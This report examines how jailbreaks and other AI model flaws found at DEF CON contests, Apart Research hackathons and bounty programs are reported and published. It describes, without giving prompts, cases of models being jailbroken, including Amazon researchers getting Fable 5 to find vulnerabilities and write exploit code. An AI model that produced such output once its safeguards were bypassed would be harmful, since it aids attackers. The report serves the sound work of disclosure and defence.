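# Reporting AI model flaws found at hackathons and red-teaming events

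## How reporting before publishing works, and what differs for AI models

Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before someone hostile does. AI companies do this in-house, but much of it now happens in public. At DEF CON 2023, a hacker convention in Las Vegas, roughly 2,200 people tested eight language models, according to Axios' *The search for a new way to report AI model flaws* (2024). Apart Research, an AI safety organization, runs hackathons whose participants look for ways to make models misbehave. Many of the flaws found this way are jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. Whoever finds one has to decide whom to tell first, how long to wait before publishing and which details to hold back.

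Software security has a long-standing custom called coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the developer about a flaw privately and publishes later, on a schedule both sides know. AI researchers have borrowed this custom, but it rests on assumptions about bugs and repairs that often don't hold for models.

### From private report to publication

In software, the finder usually has a vulnerability, a weakness that an attacker can exploit. The finder reports it privately to the vendor, the company that makes the product, with enough detail for its engineers to reproduce the problem. The vendor acknowledges the report, confirms the problem and writes a fix. Both sides keep the problem private during the embargo, the agreed period between the private report and publication. The vendor then releases the patch with a security advisory, and the finder publishes a technical account. The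 vulnerability also gets a number in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalog, so that everyone can refer to it by the same name.

When several companies' products share a weakness, a third-party coordinator, such as the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, can pass the report to every affected company and help set the publication date. CERT/CC first checks the report, and it turns away some valid ones because they are minor or its staff lack time. If it accepts the report, its staff contact the vendor, plan a publication date, help test patches and alert "downstream" companies that build the vendor's component into their own products. The vendor and the finder see a draft of the public notice a week or two before the date. If the vendor never answers, CERT/CC sends a reminder and then normally publishes anyway. The finder accepts CERT/CC's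 timetable for the CERT/CC notice but still owns the information and may publish it separately at any time.

Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC publishes a flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch exists. This rule took effect on October 9, 2000 (CERT/CC, 2000). CERT/CC publishes sooner when attackers are already using the flaw, and later when the fix requires changing a technical standard or the core of an operating system.

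Google Project Zero, a Google team that looks for unknown vulnerabilities, gives vendors 90 days to release a patch. Under its *90+30 policy*, the team publishes the technical details 30 days after the patch, so that users have time to install it. A vendor that has nearly finished can get 14 more days. If attackers are already exploiting the bug, the vendor gets seven days instead of 90.

Other deadlines are longer or shorter than these. Zero Day Initiative's *Disclosure Policy* gives vendors 120 days. Under the University of Twente's *Public disclosure statement for vendors/manufacturers*, researchers expect a reply within 21 days and consider publishing after 90, though the date is negotiable. One group of open-source security mailing lists accepts embargoes of at most 14 days, according to Dahlman's *Re: Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026).

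Without a deadline, vendors may fix flaws slowly or not at all. Project Zero's researchers let vendors choose the publication date for more than a decade, and many fixes took over six months while some never came, according to the team's policy FAQ (Google Project Zero, 2019, still updated). With deadlines, vendors had fixed 95.5% of 2,131 reported vulnerabilities on time as of July 2025. That figure probably overstates the effect of deadlines a little, since the FAQ acknowledges that some vendors prioritize Project Zero's reports over reports without deadlines. A student reporting a weekend's findings also has less influence over vendors than Google does. CERT/CC gives another reason for deadlines, which applies at least as much to unknown finders. When nobody can count on eventual publication, frustrated finders often go public on their own to pressure the vendor into acting.

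There is also pressure to shorten the wait before publishing. An embargo protects users only while nobody else knows about the bug. The Decoder's May 2026 article *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes an embargo that collapsed within hours because third parties had independently found and published the same class of vulnerability. The article recommends that researchers push for embargoes of less than 90 days.

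### What changes when the product is a model

A conventional bug either lets the attacker in or doesn't, but a language model can refuse a prompt on one run and give a harmful answer to the same prompt on the next. Developers also expect a certain rate of error. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) gives the example of a spam filter, where a report of one missed email is of little use but a report of an easy way past the filter is valuable. One bad answer from a chatbot is mostly like the one missed email, so the finder needs repeated trials and a success rate. Even then, the vendor may have updated the model without telling users, so that nobody can reproduce the result. Some outputs, however, are so unacceptable to the developer that a single instance counts.

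Fixes are also less clear-cut for AI models. In *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, who attacked ChatGPT in 2023, distinguish an exploit (a particular attack) from the vulnerability that makes it possible. They warn that a developer can often block an exploit with a simple filter but leave the vulnerability open to very different attacks. For a jailbreak, this means a patch may stop one prompt while similar prompts still work. It also means the embargo on publishing has no natural end. Someone who finds a software flaw can wait for the patch, but CERT/CC's *Common Challenges in Vulnerability Analysis and Response* reports that in conversations with the AI community, it isn't always clear what "fixing" a vulnerability would mean.

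A jailbreak transfers if it also works on other companies' models. A finder who reports a transferable jailbreak to one developer, waits 90 days and then publishes gives the other companies no warning. Lauren McIlvenny of the Software Engineering Institute, CERT/CC's parent, says in Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* that people often report AI flaws to only one vendor. Reporting to every company is tedious because each has its own form. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) try to solve this problem in *FLARE-AI* with a shared form.

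CERT/CC has coordinated at least one such case, described in its notice *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025). It notified Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI on March 6, 2025, Meta on March 18 and X on April 8, then published the notice on April 25. The first five companies therefore had 50 days before publication, and X had 17. According to the notice, various vendors changed their services to block the jailbreaks, but of the seven companies in its vendor list, only DeepSeek had supplied a statement. DeepSeek called the finding a traditional jailbreak and denied that it was an architectural vulnerability.

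Once a developer releases a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can download and run a copy, and the developer cannot recall or repair it. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), which tests eight such models, lists this among the conditions that make disclosure especially risky. The developer can use the time before publication to improve the next release, but copies already in circulation will be just as vulnerable after a 90-day wait, so the finder protects the public mainly by leaving out details.

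The last difference is that the evidence of an AI model's flaw can itself be harmful. Project Zero defends publishing unfixed bugs partly by arguing that its reports usually cover one step in a longer attack, so an attacker still has hard work to do. A jailbreak prompt can be the whole attack, which an attacker only has to paste and send. The model's answer may also be an information hazard, meaning true information that could help someone cause harm if it spreads. If the evidence is sexual material involving children, even possessing it can be a crime, and Longpre and colleagues found that most existing reporting forms give no guidance on such material.

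### Coordinated flaw disclosure

Cattell, the founder of DEF CON's AI Village, and Ghosh and Kaffee, of the AI company Hugging Face, proposed in 2024 to rebuild the software process around these differences. The CVE program defines a vulnerability as something exploitable that damages confidentiality, integrity or availability. A hiring model that marks down one group of applicants fits this definition poorly, because the harm requires no attacker. They therefore propose a broader term, "flaw", for unexpected behavior that falls outside the stated intent and scope of a model's design. Both a jailbreak and a biased answer to an innocent question can be flaws under this definition.

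This process depends on a written statement of the model's intent and scope. The natural place for it is the model card, the document in which a developer states what a model is for, how it performs and where it fails. Cattell and colleagues want an extended version that covers the whole system, including any filters around the model. Under "intent", the developer would give a mission statement and, where possible, numbers. One of their examples is a malware detector with a promised false-negative rate of 0.1, or one miss in ten, for each customer with more than 100 machines. A single missed virus would not be a flaw under that promise, but a miss rate of three in ten for one such customer would be. Under "scope", the developer would list known problems that it cannot or will not fix within the next year, so finders would have no reason to report them.

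A finder submits sample inputs, the outputs the model should not have produced, and an argument that they violate the model card. The vendor checks whether the samples support the claim, then whether the behavior is in scope and contradicts the stated intent. It can reject the report, or ask for more data if the samples look skewed. The finder can appeal any rejection to a panel of independent adjudicators. The panel may examine confidential data that the vendor won't show the finder, and if those data do not rebut the report, the panel recognizes the flaw. The system then keeps the samples and retests later versions of the model, because a flaw that disappears in one version can return in the next.

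The panel is probably the most valuable part of the scheme, because it offers an outside ruling to a finder whose report the vendor rejects. In ordinary disclosure, that finder's only recourse is to go public. Project Zero, for example, publishes the technical details when a vendor declines to fix a bug. Doing the same with a jailbreak would release a working attack on a model that nobody is repairing.

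One weakness is that the vendor writes the model card, so a developer who promises little has few flaws to answer for. Cattell and colleagues themselves point to Mistral's card as too sparse for the process. They propose a "common use" clause that would bring popular uses of a general-purpose model into scope even if the developer never listed them, but they don't set a threshold for "common". Longpre and colleagues also count violations of an implicit policy as flaws, so a sparse card protects the developer less. The 2024 proposal by Cattell and colleagues also depends on vendors agreeing to take part, and it sets neither a waiting period nor a rule about what the finder should keep out of public view. The AI Village tested the framework at DEF CON that summer.

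### Four levels of detail

Finders often talk about publishing as a yes-or-no decision. In practice they can release or withhold at least four things separately.

The least revealing thing to publish is the fact that a weakness exists. Project Zero has been experimenting with this since July 2025. In announcing the trial, Willis (2025) committed the team to naming the vendor, the product and the deadline within about a week of each report, with no technical detail. Companies that build on the product learn from the notice that a fix may be coming, and anyone can use it to measure how long vendors take. It gives attackers almost no help, and arguably even less with chatbots, since few people would be surprised to hear that one has a jailbreak.

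Naming the general kind of attack method lets other developers test their own models for the same weakness and lets researchers see which defenses are failing, but it also gives a skilled attacker a place to start. *ADVERSA* (2026), which tested models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, names the broad framings that worked but omits the wording. Its stated reason for not notifying the vendors in advance is that these framings were already well known. That reasoning is open to question, because a familiar type of attack can still have a new and unusually effective version, and a developer can't check its defenses against wording it has never seen.

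The developer needs the exact prompts more than any other detail, to reproduce the problem and test the fix. Independent researchers need them to verify the claim. But unskilled attackers can use them too, and Maple and colleagues point out that developers can tune a model to pass known prompts without making it more robust. They recommend publishing aggregate results and broad attack categories, and sharing the prompts, reusable templates and code only with authorized auditors and trusted researchers. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) similarly gives the public sanitized prompts and reserves full transcripts for affected companies and peer reviewers. This has a precedent in software, where CERT/CC continued to withhold exploit code when it adopted its 45-day rule, as Government Technology reported.

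Harmful outputs help the fewest people. A developer or an adjudicator may need them to judge how serious the jailbreak is, since a model can stop refusing and still produce nonsense. A redacted description is usually enough for the public. A prompt loses much of its value to attackers once the developer has truly fixed the model, but instructions for a weapon remain dangerous even if the model would no longer write them. A finder might therefore announce the weakness in the first week, release the prompts after a fix and never release the outputs.

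### An early 90-day wait

The researchers who attacked ChatGPT closely followed the disclosure schedule used for software. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues sent OpenAI a draft of *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* on August 30, 2023, and released the paper 90 days later, on November 28. They also sent early drafts to the makers of the public models they had studied. They called the 90-day period "standard", which it was for software, but that doesn't mean it suits a chatbot. The number seems to have come from custom more than from any estimate of how long the model would take to repair.

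That history leaves four questions to ask of any contest, hackathon or company program:

- Who is told first: the developer, the organizers, a coordinator or the public?
- How long does the finder wait, and what ends the wait?
- Which of the four levels of detail does the finder withhold, and from whom?
- Who protects the finder, and who judges the report? The terms can matter before the finder has sent a word: CERT/CC advises finders to consider the legal implications of a non-disclosure agreement, a contract that forbids them to share findings without permission, before they report anything.

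## What the DEF CON contests and Apart Research's hackathons did with their findings

Before a public contest starts, the organizers recruit the companies, agree on terms with them and decide what will happen to the transcripts. Those terms have varied widely. At DEF CON in 2023, the organizers hid which company's model had given which answer and planned to wait a year before releasing the full data. In 2024, they promised to publish everything right after the event.

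### DEF CON 2023

The Generative Red Team Challenge took place in August 2023 in the AI Village, the part of DEF CON devoted to AI security. According to the organizers' press release on Business Wire, *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, 2,244 people held 17,469 conversations with models from eight developers over two and a half days. The developers were Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI. Each participant had 50 minutes at a Chromebook to complete as many of the 21 challenges as they could. One challenge was to make the model get a calculation wrong, and another was to make it say an invented ocean or city was real. Others covered political misinformation and demeaning claims about groups of people. Independent judges reviewed the submissions, and the top three scorers each won a graphics card worth about $4,500.

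After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, people posted its failures online without telling the company first, and the few developers that had shown interest in a public contest at DEF CON backed out. In AI Village's *Generative Red Team Recap*, the organizers recall that they had offered to coordinate disclosure from the first conversation, but the companies' lawyers and communications staff still thought they were joining in the public criticism. By the end of January 2023, the organizers had decided to cancel the contest. A trial run in March and support from the White House brought the companies back. The final agreement added that the models would be anonymous and that disclosure would come six months after DEF CON, through a process similar to the CVE system.

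This arrangement protected participants well. The organizers needed access keys that the companies wouldn't cancel when someone kept asking for forbidden content, and nobody broke a company's terms of service by taking part. In return, participants gave up most of their control over what they found. AI Village chose locked-down laptops partly to reduce the temptation to bypass the disclosure process. It took inspiration from DEF CON's medical device lab, where hackers report a bug to the manufacturer at once and can blog about it after the fix, but the 2023 contest gave participants points instead.

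Alan Mislove of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy wrote that August that the organizers would first give the data to the companies so that they could improve their models. A full report would follow, and the organizers hoped to open the data to approved researchers. According to the press release, researchers who wanted to publish papers in mid-February 2024 could get a scrubbed version of the data in the second half of September 2023. A transparency report would also come out in February, and the public would get the full dataset in August 2024.

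The report came out in April, about two months late. Foreign Policy covered it on April 3 in *What an Effort to Hack Chatbots Says About AI Safety* (2024). By then the organizers had put what they called a "semi-public" dataset on GitHub, but it is unclear whether they released the full version that August.

All the partners, including the companies, received the report for review before publication, according to the extracts in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024). This is not unusual, since CERT/CC also shows vendors a draft. But two of the eight developers, Cohere and Google, had people among the report's authors, who stated that they had worked independently.

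The larger problem is that the organizers released the prompts and answers without naming the vendor behind each answer. Some vendors had supplied research models with little safety training, and others had supplied complete systems with extra filters, so a reader who finds an alarming answer can't tell which kind of system produced it. The vendor's name is among the first things Google Project Zero makes public. Without names, publication puts very little pressure on any company to fix anything. The organizers may have had no better option, since the companies had nearly stayed away.

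The long wait probably did little for security. The organizers later concluded in AI Village's *Generative Red Team 3* that the 2023 format "did not lead to the discovery of unknown flaws", and found that vendors had trouble using the results at scale. If the contest mostly produced new examples of known weaknesses, there was little new information for an embargo to protect.

### DEF CON 2024

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, described the next contest as "less flashy and more procedural" in *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024). Its only target was OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, paired with WildGuard, a model that screens for harmful requests and answers. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) reports that 495 people filed 200 flaw reports in two days, and that the organizers paid out $7,400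 of a $10,000 prize pool. Several of the paper's authors helped judge the reports, so this is largely the vendor's account.

The contest was a live test of the coordinated flaw disclosure framework, in which the finder has to show that a model's behavior contradicts its model card. One claim on OLMo's card was that the model would refuse at least 95% of toxic questions about members of minority groups. A single toxic answer could not disprove this claim, so participants had to submit a set of prompts and answers that showed a tendency.

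The organizers had deliberately filled the card with claims that no model could satisfy, which gave participants plenty to attack. This avoided the problem of the sparse model card, but a company probably wouldn't do the same for a product it sells.

Participants got a rubric with three criteria and not much other guidance:

- Significance: does the problem matter?
- Evidence: do the data support the claim?
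- Consistency: does the behavior contradict the documentation?

The vendor panel sat in the room, with members from the Allen Institute and the UL Research Institutes, which worked together on OLMo's safety. Volunteer ombudspeople took the participants' point of view and helped them get their reports into acceptable shape. The software logged every prompt and answer, so nobody could submit only the failures.

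The panel checked significance first and did a full review only if a report passed the quicker checks. It returned most reports at the first stage, usually because the participant had shown another example of a known type of failure. McGregor and colleagues think the event would have failed without talking to participants in person. This suggests a risk in collecting flaw reports through a web form, where a rejected finder gets a short message and no conversation.

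The panel had trouble telling what some of the 200 reports were about. While processing them, its members discovered that the organizers had connected WildGuard to OLMo more permissively than expected. When WildGuard caught a harmful request, it instructed OLMo to refuse, but OLMo could still comply. Some of the successful jailbreaks therefore probably reflected that weekend's setup as much as either model, and participants had no way to know this.

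#### Why single jailbreaks stopped earning $50

DEF CON attendees are used to proving a vulnerability with one working attack, and many submitted one working jailbreak. The panel considered this weak evidence of a flaw but didn't want to discourage people. During the first day it introduced two tiers, with $50 for an interesting single prompt and $500 for a demonstration of systematic failure.

The $50 bounty kept people involved, but it also gave them a reason to mass-produce jailbreaks. At the end of the first day, the panel announced that single jailbreaks no longer qualified for the $50. Anyone with a jailbreak now had to show a more general failure and compete for $500. Other kinds of single prompts could still earn $50.

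McGregor and colleagues follow one security engineer through these changes. He was frustrated when the panel rejected his individual jailbreaks, did better once the $50 tier existed, and was frustrated again when the panel closed it to jailbreaks. After several conversations with the panel, he produced systematic demonstrations, won two $500 bounties and a $1,000 bonus for the best body of work, and left with $2,350. McGregor and colleagues think he wouldn't have kept going without the early $50 payments. They recommend that vendors reward single examples in some way, but with a limit.

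#### The legal-advice report

A report about legal advice won the prize for the best single submission. Its author, a researcher who described the contest for CSET, started with a jailbreak, as most other participants did, and earned a first bounty for it. A conversation with one of the organizers then led the researcher to attack the model card instead.

The card described OLMo as suitable for all common uses and did not mention legal advice. The researcher first got the model to agree with popular misconceptions about the law, but someone had to read each answer closely to check that it was wrong. The researcher then asked about laws that don't exist, where a judge can recognize the failure at a glance because any summary has to be invented. When asked to summarize a fictitious Nevada bill on "AI sanitation", OLMo supplied a bill number and described the contents.

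The first version of the report had eight prompts and statistics on how often each one worked. The panel replied that the report was close to earning a high-tier bounty but needed 20 different prompts. The researcher wrote 12 more, mostly by changing the fictitious documents, and resubmitted. The panel accepted the report and changed the model card to warn that OLMo might accidentally give professional advice and was no substitute for a qualified professional.

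The developer had already ruled out legal advice in a separate document that the participants hadn't seen, so the report exposed a discrepancy between two of the developer's documents as well as a weakness in the model. The fix changed only the documentation, so OLMo would presumably still have summarized the imaginary bill afterward. McGregor and colleagues argue that the new warning makes "responsible users" much less likely to repeat the mistake of lawyers who have filed chatbot-invented cases in court. That seems optimistic, because few people who ask a chatbot for legal help will have read its model card.

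When a report called for a documentation fix, the panel could make the change during the event, so there was no reason to keep the report private afterward. But the developer could address the new jailbreaks only in later versions of OLMo and WildGuard.

#### Publishing everything

In AI Village's *Announcing Generative Red Team 2 at DEF CON 32*, the organizers promised to publish every report, appeal and model response immediately after the contest, hoping that others would use them as case studies. The public dataset, described in AI Village's *Generative Red Team 2 Dataset*, contains all the raw data they collected. In 2023 the organizers had agreed to wait six months before publishing and to conceal the vendors, but in 2024 everyone knew the vendor and the plan included no embargo.

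This openness was easier with OLMo than it would have been with the 2023 models, because there was only one developer to persuade and it already gave its model away, so anyone could attack their own copy. But as with any open model, the developer couldn't repair copies already in circulation. Most of the submissions tried to get past the guardrails and obtain harmful output, and McGregor and colleagues confirm that some of the jailbreaks were new to the safety team. Publishing all the raw data therefore meant releasing working prompts and harmful answers before the developer had a fix.

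The danger was probably small, because OLMo was much less capable than the leading models of 2024 and its harmful answers were unlikely to help anyone much. The same policy would be far harder to defend for a model that can give competent help with a weapon. McGregor and colleagues don't present it as a general rule. They acknowledge that it is still an open question what to disclose, when to disclose it, and what the vendor must fix.

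For the 2025 contest, the organizers offered bounties for errors and gaps in evaluations, the tests developers use to back up the claims on a model card. According to AI Village, they had learned in 2024 that a faulty evaluation could give false assurance about a model.

### Apart Research's hackathons

Participants have more choice at an Apart Research hackathon, where small teams choose a project within a broad theme, work on it for a weekend and submit a short paper. The organizers therefore can't know in advance which models the teams will attack or what they will find. Kamil, who runs Apart's operations, says in *AIxBio Hackathon* that Apart had run more than 55 events with over 7,000 participants by spring 2026.

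When Apart announced a hackathon on AI and democracy for May 2024, it warned that publishing some projects carelessly could be risky and said that a Responsible Disclosure Policy covers all its events and research. The announcement did not include the policy's terms, so participants could not learn from it whether to contact a developer before publishing or how long to wait.

Some of the projects that weekend involved attacks on AI models. One winning team tested a method for making open models forget hazardous knowledge. Another built a tool that generates convincing fake comments for US government consultations. Apart published descriptions of the four winners within about two months and linked to the other entries, but did not mention whether any team had told a developer first. For a general technique or an open model, there may not have been an obvious company to tell.

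In June 2024 Apart held another hackathon on testing models with Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems. Apart described the eight best projects in *Finding Deception in Language Models* while several of the teams were still developing their projects. An upcoming conference can also lead teams to publish quickly. Apart's January 2026 hackathon on AI manipulation drew more than 500 people and 70 projects, and the organizers invited the best teams to present posters at a workshop in Paris on February 26, 46 days after the event. A team that found a flaw in a commercial model and wanted to give the company 90 days to fix it would have had to miss the workshop or leave out the details.

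Apart's most specific safeguards are those it planned for a hackathon on AI and biosecurity on April 24–26, 2026. This was not a red-teaming contest. Teams were to build defenses, such as software that checks DNA orders for dangerous sequences. Hoelscher-Obermaier, Raldúa Veuthey and colleagues (2026), in *The AI × Biosecurity Research Hackathon*, described four safeguards before the event took place:

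- The organizers would have submissions reviewed for information hazards before making them public.
- They would restrict the release of code and data that could make misuse easier.
- They had rejected proposed tracks that would have directly stress-tested biosafety measures.
- They would hold a session on responsible disclosure and information hazards.

Rejecting a track is the most cautious of these measures because it prevents risky findings from being made, but it also keeps defenders from learning about the weakness. The remaining tracks can still produce such findings. One invited teams to benchmark open-source DNA screening tools, and a good benchmark reveals which dangerous sequences a tool misses. The organizers asked those teams to contribute improvements to the tools, which would at least involve the tools' maintainers.

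The review takes place before release, early enough to affect what the public sees. But Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues don't specify who would do it, how a team could contest a decision, or when anyone would notify the maker of an affected product. An event that tests commercial models would need answers to all three. Their paper is a plan for an event with more than 100 expected teams, so it can't report how well the safeguards worked.

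### The CAMLIS exercise

Organizers can also make the opposite mistake and never publish. In October 2024 Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that had helped run the 2023 DEF CON contest, held a red-teaming exercise with a US government partner at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning in information security. An online qualifying round run with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had drawn 457 people, and the organizers picked the red teamers from the 30 top scorers. According to *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025), four companies or other model owners submitted systems, including a video generator and software for answering questions about documents.

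The red teamers tried to make the systems misbehave in six categories of risk and judged how useful NIST's guide to generative AI risks was for this kind of testing. Their assessment of the guide was relevant well beyond the four participants, because any organization that relied on the guide could have learned where it falls short.

WIRED reported in August 2025 that the government had never published the report on the exercise. A participant confirmed this the following month in a blog post, *unofficial publication* (2025), and said the report documented the vulnerabilities the red teamers had found and the exploits they had used. The participant hints at a reason by pointing to the timing, January 2025, when the US administration changed, but gives no evidence for it.

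Kennedy and colleagues described the design of the exercise a year afterward, but listed none of the vulnerabilities and still called the government partner "undisclosed". That November, NIST (2025) published a report on the wider pilot program that had included the qualifying round.

The four model owners may have received the findings privately, which could have helped their own users, but other developers whose models had similar weaknesses got no warning. CERT/CC's terms would have worked better because they leave the finder free to publish. At CAMLIS, the red teamers' work went into a report that someone else had to release, apparently with no date after which they could release it themselves.

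## How AI companies receive jailbreak reports and when finders may publish

Someone who finds a working jailbreak at a hackathon and has no organizer to pass it on has to use whatever channel the model's developer offers. These channels vary widely, even within one company. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) found in August that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with any concrete route for jailbreak reports.

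| Channel | Who can report | Reward | When the finder may publish | Telling other developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's biology bounty | Accepted applicants who sign an NDA | Up to $50,000 | NDA covers all findings | Unclear |
| Anthropic's weapons bounty | Accepted applicants who sign an NDA | Up to $25,000 in 2025 | Only with Anthropic's consent, even after a fix | Unclear |
| Anthropic's cyber jailbreak channel | Anyone, without an NDA | None | Once both sides agree on timing | Allowed |
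| Google, Meta and xAI vulnerability programs | Nobody: jailbreaks are out of scope | None | No terms | No terms |

### The weapons bounties

A bug bounty pays outsiders for reports of weaknesses, under rules the company sets. OpenAI and Anthropic both offer bounties for universal jailbreaks, which work across a wide range of harmful requests. OpenAI's program covers biology, and Anthropic's covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

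OpenAI's program grew out of one for its GPT-5.5 model that opened in April 2026. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and sign an NDA if OpenAI accepts them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) required participants to write one prompt that got the model to answer five biosafety questions, starting from a fresh chat and without triggering moderation. The first to succeed would earn $25,000, and OpenAI could pay smaller sums for partial success. In July, OpenAI (2026) turned this into an ongoing program for GPT-5.6 and later models and doubled the reward to $50,000. That is still much less than the top payout in its bug bounty program, which it raised in November to $172,000 for exceptional critical findings, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*.

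Anthropic began its invite-only jailbreak bounties in 2024. It planned then to open the program more widely, but two years later it still chose who could take part. In spring 2025, it offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of safeguards it hadn't yet released (Anthropic, 2025). It then moved the participants to a new program for Claude Opus 4. In an earlier round with 183 active participants, a jailbreak counted as universal only if the model answered all ten forbidden questions in detail.

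A fixed list of questions leaves less room for dispute than a general judgment of how serious a jailbreak is. But someone at the company still has to decide whether each answer is good enough, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that participants can't see the grading rubric.

Both companies strictly limit what participants may publish. OpenAI applies its NDA to "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications". Anthropic's terms, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote them, forbid participants from disclosing any jailbreaks "(even resolved ones)" without the company's express consent. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also find it unclear whether a participant may warn a second developer whose model has the same weakness, so anyone with a transferable jailbreak should ask before signing. Submitting a result to one of these bounties could also prevent a hackathon team from presenting the same work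 at a workshop a month later.

A finder who is not accepted, or who won't sign, has few options. The public Safety Bug Bounty that OpenAI (2026) launched in March excludes jailbreaks. OpenAI may consider other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have a clear remedy. Under terms dated May 2026, Anthropic also excludes jailbreaks from its security bounty and asks finders to report them by email instead.

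Anthropic also lists an address for jailbreak reports among its voluntary commitments, so Barton-Cooper and Gleave slightly overstate the case against it when they conclude that people outside the bounties have nowhere safe to report a weapons jailbreak. But an email address is a poor substitute for a program. Under its security bounty, Anthropic acknowledges reports within three business days, promises not to sue researchers who act in good faith, and lets them publish after it has confirmed the timing in writing. It is unclear whether any of these terms apply to someone who emails a jailbreak.

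### How the Fable 5 suspension led to a more open channel

Anthropic created its channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks, which get a model to help with hacking, in response to an emergency in June 2026. On June 9 the company released Claude Fable 5. It also gave Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners who use it to defend software.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. After learning of the researchers' report, the US government imposed export controls on June 12 that required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and a second model. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models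 for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

Anthropic considers the jailbreak minor. In its tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic has a stake in this judgment, since the finding led to its new product being off the market for almost three weeks, but anyone with a copy of Amazon's report could repeat the tests.

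The company also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens what users ask for and what the model writes. It blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocks more harmless coding requests than before.

In this episode, a government acted on a jailbreak report within days, even though the usual reporting process had no agreed standard for how serious a jailbreak has to be before anyone should act. Quartz (2026) also reported that Anthropic responded with plans to work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common severity scale, and to open a program on the bug bounty platform HackerOne for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5.

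According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone can submit a jailbreak to the HackerOne program without an NDA, but Anthropic doesn't pay for submissions. Under the program's terms, finders may report the jailbreak to other affected companies and may publish it once they have coordinated the timing with Anthropic.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute this openness to outside pressure, since the weapons program stayed closed even though its risks are at least as severe. The timing supports their explanation. But a more principled reason to treat the two differently is that defenders routinely learn from published software vulnerabilities, while very few people have a protective use for instructions to make a chemical weapon. This would justify stricter rules about prompts and answers in the weapons program, but it wouldn't explain why a participant can't warn another developer.

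The cyber channel also has weaknesses. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention no deadline for cases where the finder and Anthropic can't agree on a publication date. The lack of payment could also matter, because a working jailbreak can be sold. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that Anthropic itself has warned that finders may be tempted to sell to criminals if legitimate channels don't pay well.

### Scoring how serious a jailbreak is

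The severity scale is called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS). In the early draft that Anthropic published, reviewers score a jailbreak on four axes:

- Capability gain: how far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have?
- Breadth: how many different targets and tasks does it work on?
- Ease of weaponization: how little effort and skill does it take to turn the technique into an attack?
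- Discoverability: how easily could an attacker get hold of the technique?

The sum of the scores gives a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Otherwise, reviewers can raise the calculated level, for example if no fix is likely soon, but they can't lower it.

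Anthropic illustrates the first axis with Log4Shell, a vulnerability that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover it that month, when no other tool could, would have been serious, but one that does so today scores zero because every scanner already detects the vulnerability. By this reasoning, the Amazon finding would presumably have scored at or near zero, since weaker models could do the same work.

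On the fourth axis, discoverability, a jailbreak known only to a trusted reporter who keeps it confidential can score zero, while a public one gets the maximum score. This makes sense as a measure of immediate danger, but a company that sorts reports by CJS level could give a confidential report lower priority than the same jailbreak posted on social media, which gives an impatient finder a reason to post.

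With a public scale, finders at least know what the company is looking for. Anthropic's reviewers still assign the four scores, though, so who should do the grading remains an open question. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the scale and want other developers to adopt it, partly because a jailbreak that gets the top rating at one company may be treated as minor at another.

In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed its own system for rating jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, compares it to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, the usual scale for software vulnerabilities.

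### Companies that exclude jailbreaks

Google, Meta and xAI (now SpaceXAI) exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability programs, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. These programs cover conventional security problems, such as stolen company data or a way into another user's account.

Such exclusions were already common in 2025. For *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) compiled a list of 264 AI companies from product lists by the research firm Gartner. They looked for each company's disclosure policy on bounty platforms, in websites' published security files, and through search engines. They manually coded the 168 policies they found and used archived copies to track changes in those that mentioned AI.

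They found no public reporting channel at 96 of the companies, or 36%. Only 48, or 18%, mentioned AI vulnerabilities. Eleven policies mentioned jailbreaking, and just three of those accepted reports of it, but all nine policies that mentioned AI flaws giving access to data accepted reports of them.

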